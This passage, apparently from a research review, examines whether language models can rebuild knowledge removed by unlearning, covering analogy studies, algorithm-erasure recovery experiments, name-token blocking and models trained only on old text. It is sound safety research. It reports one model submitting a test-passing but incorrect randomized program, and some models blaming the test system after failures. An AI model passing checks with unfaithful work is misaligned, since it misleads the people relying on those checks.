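People who compared the second and third methods found the analogy-based solution more novel 78% of the time and judged it a reasonable approach 67% of the time. Analogies also made the answers more varied. Shen and colleagues estimated that 150 answers to the same problem amounted to about 6 different ones with the plain request, 8 with the request for other fields and 16 with analogies.

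The plain request is similar to the tumour puzzle without the hint. The models could find distant sources, but rarely did until told to look. The parallel is imperfect because the models already knew standard solutions to some of the problems and had little reason to look further. A model that had lost the standard solution might search more widely. Its user could also ask for analogies, for about two cents per problem.

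The researchers then chose one promising solution for each of four problems and had a coding agent build it. To predict how cells respond to a treatment, a model had drawn on economics, where consumers react differently to a change in policy. Economists handle this with mixture models, which divide a population into groups that behave differently. Adding a mixture model to an existing method reduced the error in the predicted range of responses from 1.65 to 0.13. For measuring how the two halves of the brain influence each other, a method inspired by communication networks agreed fairly well with the published one, with a correlation of 0.73, but did not clearly improve on it.

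This is the best evidence so far that models can carry a method from one body of knowledge to another. It shows less about how often they succeed, because the researchers selected the four solutions and did not build the rest. They also had published data to test each of the four against. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that not every analogy leads to a workable solution and that finding those that do remains a bottleneck.

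Nobody had removed any knowledge from these models, and the methods they reused from other fields were already well documented there. After removal, a model's remaining knowledge may include no method it can reuse, or only one that needs changing.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Lewis and Mitchell's main criticism was that models failed when the material was unfamiliar. The ARC-AGI tests, designed to measure this kind of reasoning, show how much models have improved since. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the solver has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

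In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% on the tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Progress on the games was faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced them in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve them all and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

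These results make it hard to argue that models can apply only rules they have seen before. If rebuilding removed knowledge depended mainly on abstract reasoning, relying on evidence from 2023 and 2024 models would lead us to greatly underestimate how well models can do it.

However, the puzzles test only part of what reconstruction requires. The solver doesn't have to recall a source from a distant subject, because the puzzle supplies the examples, and it needs almost no knowledge of the world. Working out a rule from examples of that same rule is closer to induction than to analogy. The puzzles are also designed to be solvable from what they show, so in the notation used earlier, the examples leave H(Y | K) close to zero. The games also respond to every move, so a model can try an idea and drop it if it fails. A model trying to rebuild removed knowledge may have neither enough information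 to determine the answer nor feedback on its attempts.

### Why the conclusion needs testing

Gentner's 2025 article calls analogy an inductive process whose inferences are "not guaranteed to be correct". Water, for example, is a good analogy for heat, and people often use it for electricity too. Water flows out of a broken pipe, and heat likewise escapes through a gap in the wall of a heated house. But the same analogy wrongly predicts that current will pour out of a broken wire in an ordinary electric circuit, when the current actually stops.

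Both predictions follow Gentner's rules equally well, since each carries over a cause and its effect and pairs the objects one to one. One is false because air does not normally conduct electricity. Someone who knows this fact about the target can reject the false prediction at once. A model that has lost its knowledge of electricity may lack this fact, and further study of water will not provide it.

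The water analogy is still useful because it correctly suggests that a narrower wire of the same material lets less current through. But without knowledge of electricity, the model can't tell the good prediction from the bad one unless someone cuts a wire and sees whether the lamp goes out.

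## Tests that remove a result and ask the model to find it again

A few researchers have removed a known result from a model, or trained a model only on text that predates the result, and then tested whether the model could find it again. Most have either removed knowledge without asking the model to rebuild it, or tested reasoning in models with nothing removed.

### A proposal for a checkable test

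Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed such a test to find out whether language models can make scientific discoveries or only repeat what they have read. Let T be a known result, such as a theorem. The experimenter first lists what Yang calls the forget-closure of T, which includes:

- every statement of T, with its paraphrases, proofs and code
- intermediate results that lead to T
- chains of facts from which someone could infer T

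The experimenter makes the model unlearn all of this and checks that the model no longer shows it. The model then has to derive T from basic axioms and tools, in a form a computer can check, such as a formal proof or a program that passes hidden tests.

Deciding where the forget-closure ends is hard. If T is a theorem of arithmetic, a closure containing everything that implies T would include the axioms and leave the model nothing to reason from. Yang excludes the axioms from the closure, but the experimenter still has to choose which intermediate results to remove, and that choice determines how difficult the test is. If only T is removed, the model may be one step away from it, but if all the intermediate results are removed too, the model has to redo the work of many people.

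Removing a forget-closure can also leave behind results that are analogous to the target. Prim's algorithm does not imply Dijkstra's, so it would stay in the model, which could use it to rebuild Dijkstra's by analogy.

### Twenty erased algorithms

Yang's paper contains no experiments, but Zhao and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test in a study released in April 2026 and later revised. They removed 20 textbook algorithms, one at a time, from three open models. Two were 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3: Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which does not. The third, Gemma-4-12B, has 12 billion parameters and also reasons before answering.

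The removal had two stages. In the first, the model learned from about 3,000 examples to treat the algorithm's name as unfamiliar. To make these examples, the researchers replaced the name in a question with a random string, recorded the original model's answer, and put the name back. In the second stage, the model wrote several answers to each of 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm. Another language model judged the answers, and training reinforced those that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm.

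The researchers then asked each model roughly 50 new questions per algorithm. The forgetting rate is the share of responses in which the judge found no knowledge of the algorithm, either in the answer or in the written reasoning. It averaged 96% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 94% for Instruct and 90% for Gemma.

In the recovery test, the model received a programming problem that the missing algorithm solves and a limit on how long the solution could take. It had to invent a method, and could run Python code and revise its program for up to 20 rounds. After each failed submission, a copy of the same unlearned model explained what had gone wrong. The researchers counted a success only if the program passed every test in time and they found it correct when they read it. They ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each of three hint levels:

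| Average success rate | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, no hint | 80.7% | 38.0% | 80.3% |
| After unlearning, no hint | 30.1% | 6.6% | 35.2% |
| After unlearning, general hint | 38.8% | 13.3% | 40.5% |
| After unlearning, step-by-step hint | 72.5% | 46.6% | 73.2% |

Without a hint, Thinking recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms at least once, Instruct 6 and Gemma 11. For nine algorithms, no model succeeded in any trial. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that were easier by a programming website's ratings, but none recovered any of the six harder ones. The other two had no rating.

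### What the models could and could not find

Kadane's algorithm was the easiest to recover. It finds the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list by calculating, for each number xᵢ, the best sum that ends there:

best(i) = max(xᵢ, best(i − 1) + xᵢ)

For the list 4, −6, 5, 2, these sums are 4, −2, 5 and 7, so the answer is 7. The whole method depends on the single idea that a run either continues or starts again at each number.

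Strassen's algorithm multiplies two large square grids of numbers, called matrices. The usual method splits each matrix into quarters and does eight smaller multiplications. Strassen's method needs only seven, one of which is (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂), where each letter with a subscript is one quarter of a matrix. Using the same method for each smaller multiplication, at every level, reduces the work for an n × n matrix from about n³ steps to about n^2.81. The seven products follow from ordinary algebra, but nothing in the problem suggests which sums to multiply.

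Qwen3-4B-Thinking had a forgetting rate of 100% for both algorithms. It then recovered Kadane's in 96.1% of trials and Strassen's in none. Its results for these and four other algorithms were:

| Algorithm | Forgetting rate | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | 72.1% | 100% | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
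| Prim | 100% | 99.2% | 0% | 10.2% | 100% |
| Moore Vote (finds the majority item in a list) | 97.4% | 96.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt (finds a word in a text) | 95.0% | 100% | 0% | 15.6% | 56.2% |
| Strassen | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

This model's score of zero on Strassen's algorithm is weak evidence of forgetting, because the model could not solve the problem before unlearning either. Prim, Moore Vote and Knuth-Morris-Pratt are better examples of lost knowledge, because the model solved them almost every time before unlearning and never afterwards. Gemma, however, did lose Strassen's algorithm, going from 60.9% to zero.

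Moore Vote also shows that difficulty ratings are only a rough guide. It is in the easiest group, and its few lines of code are easy to follow, but the method is apparently hard to think of. The program keeps one candidate and a counter. It adds one when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts one when it doesn't, and picks a new candidate whenever the counter reaches zero.

### What a hint gives away

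General hints varied in how much they revealed. The hint for Dijkstra's algorithm was to keep choosing the unvisited place that seems closest to the start and use it to update the distances of its neighbours, which is most of the algorithm. With this hint, Instruct's success rate rose from 8.6% to 35.9%. The hint for Strassen's algorithm was to split the matrices into quarters and use fewer than eight multiplications. This gave the goal but not the method, and no model succeeded.

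The step-by-step hints gave the removed knowledge back to the model. For Strassen's algorithm, the hint listed all seven products, and Gemma then succeeded in 88.3% of trials. Such trials mainly test whether an unlearned model can still turn instructions into a program, and on average it could. With these hints, Instruct did slightly better after unlearning (46.6%) than before (44.8%).

For some algorithms, though, a large gap remained. Given full instructions for Knuth-Morris-Pratt, Thinking succeeded in all trials before unlearning and in 56.2% after. Unlearning may have damaged its ability to work on this problem, but the gap doesn't prove this, because the original model could also ignore the instructions and write the program from memory.

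### Feedback and repeated attempts

When a program failed and the models got no explanation, their later attempts became shorter and contained fewer new ideas. Some stopped trying or attributed the failure to the testing system. Zhao and colleagues call this thought collapse. Feedback reduced it. Thinking's average success rate was 20.5% without feedback, 30.1% with explanations from a copy of itself, and 36.6% with explanations from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

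The number of algorithms Thinking could recover stayed at ten in all three cases. Over 128 trials, it found each of the ten in the first round of at least one trial. Feedback helped it repair a promising idea but not find one it had missed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that starting afresh more often would widen the range more than longer revision would.

Someone trying to recover removed knowledge could make many more than 128 attempts. If the trials are independent, zero successes in 128 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, because

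(1 − 0.023)¹²⁸ ≈ 0.05

With a true success rate of 1%, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The rate may be zero for a model that always starts with the wrong approach.

Making many attempts helps only if there is a way to recognise the one that worked. In this study, the tests could do that within seconds, and they also guided the models, for instance by rejecting methods that were too slow. Nobody can check laboratory knowledge this quickly, so the recovery rates are better evidence about programs than about biology.

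Even automatic tests can pass a faulty answer. For Moore Vote, Gemma wrote a program that picks 64 items from the list in a fixed pseudo-random order and counts how often each occurs. The right answer makes up more than half the list, so the program almost always finds it, and it passed every test. The researchers rejected it because someone who knows the order can construct a list on which it fails. Still, it might satisfy a user who only wanted the majority item. A developer trying to block a capability would want to block any method that works well enough, so counting only faithful recoveries can understate what remains.

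### Why the recovery rates are hard to interpret

Zhao and colleagues did not establish that the algorithms were gone from the weights. Their probe questions let the model say it was unsure, so a model that had only learned to claim ignorance could reach a forgetting rate of 100%. Knowledge left in the weights could therefore explain some of the recoveries. The 96.1% result for Kadane's algorithm may mean that the model can easily work the algorithm out, or that it never lost it.

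One successful trial for Dijkstra's algorithm looks partly like recall. Thinking first treated all roads as equally long, then tried a different standard method that was too slow. In the fourth round, it found that it could meet the time limit by scanning all the remaining places for the nearest one instead of using a heap, a structure that keeps items sorted by priority. The usual fast version of Dijkstra's algorithm uses a heap, so the model may have been recalling one version and adapting it.

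The training could also have made recovery harder. The judge for Dijkstra's algorithm was told to penalise any correct account of its main mechanism, including one "presented as a fresh derivation". This discouraged the model from working the algorithm out as well as from remembering it. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this effect by training only on conceptual questions and leaving out the programming tasks. The results with hints suggest that they largely succeeded, but a model can follow a method given in the prompt and still avoid proposing it unprompted.

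Unlearning also did some general damage. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 68.0%. After it unlearned an algorithm for reversing a text-compression step, it scored 45.6%, so its failure to recover that algorithm is weak evidence about its ability to invent.

In a few cases, success rates rose after unlearning. Gemma solved the shortest-route problem in 52.3% of trials before it unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm and in 88.3% afterwards. Removing knowledge should not help, so the rate must also depend on how the model approaches the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained only one unlearned model for each algorithm and starting model, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs.

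Calling the recovery rate an approximate upper bound is therefore reasonable if residue is the main source of error. But the model's true ability to reinvent may be higher if the training also suppressed ideas it could otherwise have had.

### Did the models use analogy?

The study was not designed to test analogy, and its instructions discouraged it. The model was prompted to derive a new approach and not just adapt existing algorithms. During unlearning, the judge for Dijkstra's algorithm also penalised any suggestion that Prim's algorithm could be used to find shortest routes.

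Some failures still show where an analogy can go wrong. In one, Thinking generated the central idea of Dijkstra's algorithm, which is to always take the place with the smallest current distance next. It then dropped the idea because it associated it with Prim's algorithm, which solves a different problem. The model had retrieved the source of the analogy and could have tested the idea in seconds, but it treated the resemblance as a reason to stop. The judge's penalty may have trained it to do so.

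Zhao and colleagues removed one algorithm at a time, so a model that lost Dijkstra's algorithm still had Prim's, and vice versa. Gemma recovered Dijkstra's in 88.3% of trials but Prim's in only 3.1%, and Thinking's rates were 55.5% and zero. If the models could easily rebuild one algorithm from the other by analogy, they might be expected to do so in both directions, because the two differ in only one term.

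One possible explanation is that the erasure was incomplete. Dijkstra's algorithm had the lowest forgetting rate of all 20 algorithms in all three models, so more of it may have survived. Erasing both algorithms together would help settle this. Another useful test would be to tell the model to look for a similar problem without naming one, much like the hint Gick and Holyoak gave people. None of Zhao and colleagues' example hints did this.

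### Recognition and names

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much models depend on the names of algorithms. They left the weights unchanged and stopped the model from writing the tokens that begin the names. For Dijkstra's algorithm on Thinking, they blocked 42 tokens, which also covered misspellings and the names of related methods, including Prim's.

They tried this without hints on Thinking, Gemma-4-12B and two larger models. The average success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points, although the models still had all the knowledge. Blocking the tokens also made the models worse at unrelated mathematics and programming, but by much less. A name seems to help a model retrieve the rest of an algorithm, which is another reason not to treat a failure to answer as proof that the knowledge is missing.

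Names also mattered in a test of scientific judgement. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence in each of five cases. Three cases came from the history of science, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's aether theory, and the researchers constructed the other two for comparison. With the real names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced the names, it was right in 48%, about the same as chance.

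The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling the episodes, not judging them. But names also raised accuracy from 25% to 83% on the constructed cases, where the model had no famous episode to recall. Meaningful names may make a case easier to understand, and with only five cases, the experiment can't separate that effect from recall.

### Would stronger models do better?

The models that Zhao and colleagues unlearned were small for 2026. In their name-blocking test, success rates fell by 19% and 21% of their original values for the two larger models, which have 27 and 31 billion parameters, compared with 28% and 39% for the smaller Thinking and Gemma-4-12B. With the names blocked, the larger models still solved the tasks for two of the hardest algorithms in 31% to 69% of trials, while the smaller ones never did. The larger models may have done better because of recall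 as much as invention, since the algorithms had not been removed from the models in this test.

New mathematics gives stronger evidence about invention, since a model can't recall a proof that nobody has found. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

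The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Given results like these, it would be a mistake to treat the failures of 4-billion-parameter models as a limit on what language models can work out.

The Riemann proof differs from a reconstruction test because Claude had lost no knowledge and worked with an expert. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with a simpler version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting where two ideas might be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Carrying ideas from one setting to another is close to analogy, but here a person directed it. A user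 trying to rebuild dangerous knowledge may lack the expertise to guide a model this way.

People also heard about the proof because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often similar attempts fail. Zhao and colleagues' 128 trials measure this for their algorithms.

More fundamentally, a proof follows from axioms that the model already has, so H(Y | K) in the earlier notation is zero and the difficulty is finding the argument. Stronger models will probably search better, so removal will protect less of this kind of knowledge as models improve. But proving the Riemann hypothesis would not show that a model can recover a measurement that its remaining knowledge does not determine.

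### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can train a model only on text from before a discovery, so that it has no residue of the result, instead of removing the discovery from a modern model. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that telling a modern model to pretend it is living in an earlier year is not enough, because later knowledge still appears in its answers.

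In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They hope to test whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

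So far they have reported a more modest test. They showed Talkie and smaller models trained on old text a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts per problem, the models solved far fewer problems than models trained on web pages, but the share they solved rose slowly with model size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, they gave Talkie a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

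This required Talkie to recognize that decoding reverses encoding, and the answer could not have come from a programming textbook. But the prompt supplied the language and nearly all of the program, so Talkie only had to make a small correction. It did not have to find a source for the analogy.

Collections of old text can also contain modern knowledge, because old books sometimes have modern introductions and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though a filter had removed documents that seemed anachronistic.

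Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, looked for such leaks more systematically. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913, and tested it and several similar models on 1,744 historical events. An answer counted as correct only if it gave accurate information that wasn't in the question. The version of Talkie trained to follow instructions gave correct answers for 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The best versions of TypewriterLM did so for about 20% of earlier events and at most 0.6% of later ones.

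These leaks look small, but the model can recall only a fifth of the events in its training period, so it would probably also fail to recall most of what had leaked. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the dating of periodicals. The library catalogue listed each series under the year it began, so later volumes ended up in the training data. Even one such volume could affect the result of a rediscovery test if it described the discovery being tested.

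GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, provides the closest thing to such a test in physics. Its developer trained it to reason about findings that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and the radiation from hot objects. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 for one version on a physics evaluation. The model receives the puzzling evidence and has to explain why the old theory fails, which is easier than finding the theory that replaced it. Rewarding better explanations during training may also have steered the model towards modern explanations.

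The dates of the training texts are another problem. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the model behind the physics versions received extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck had already proposed in 1900 that hot objects emit energy in fixed amounts, so those texts may have included part of the answer. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version, acknowledges that the standard base model's training data also includes some later text.

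Failures by these models would also be hard to interpret, because the models are weak at science in general. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, GPT-1900 scored 36.7% on an easy set of multiple-choice school science questions, TypewriterLM 43.3% and Talkie 55.8%, while a modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 77.4%. Part of the difference comes from modern subjects and language in the questions, and part from errors in the scanned training text. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on transcriptions made by people.

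The supply of old text limits how far researchers can scale such models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would allow a cleaner test than unlearning for results from before 1931, but it would be far weaker than the models now helping to prove theorems.
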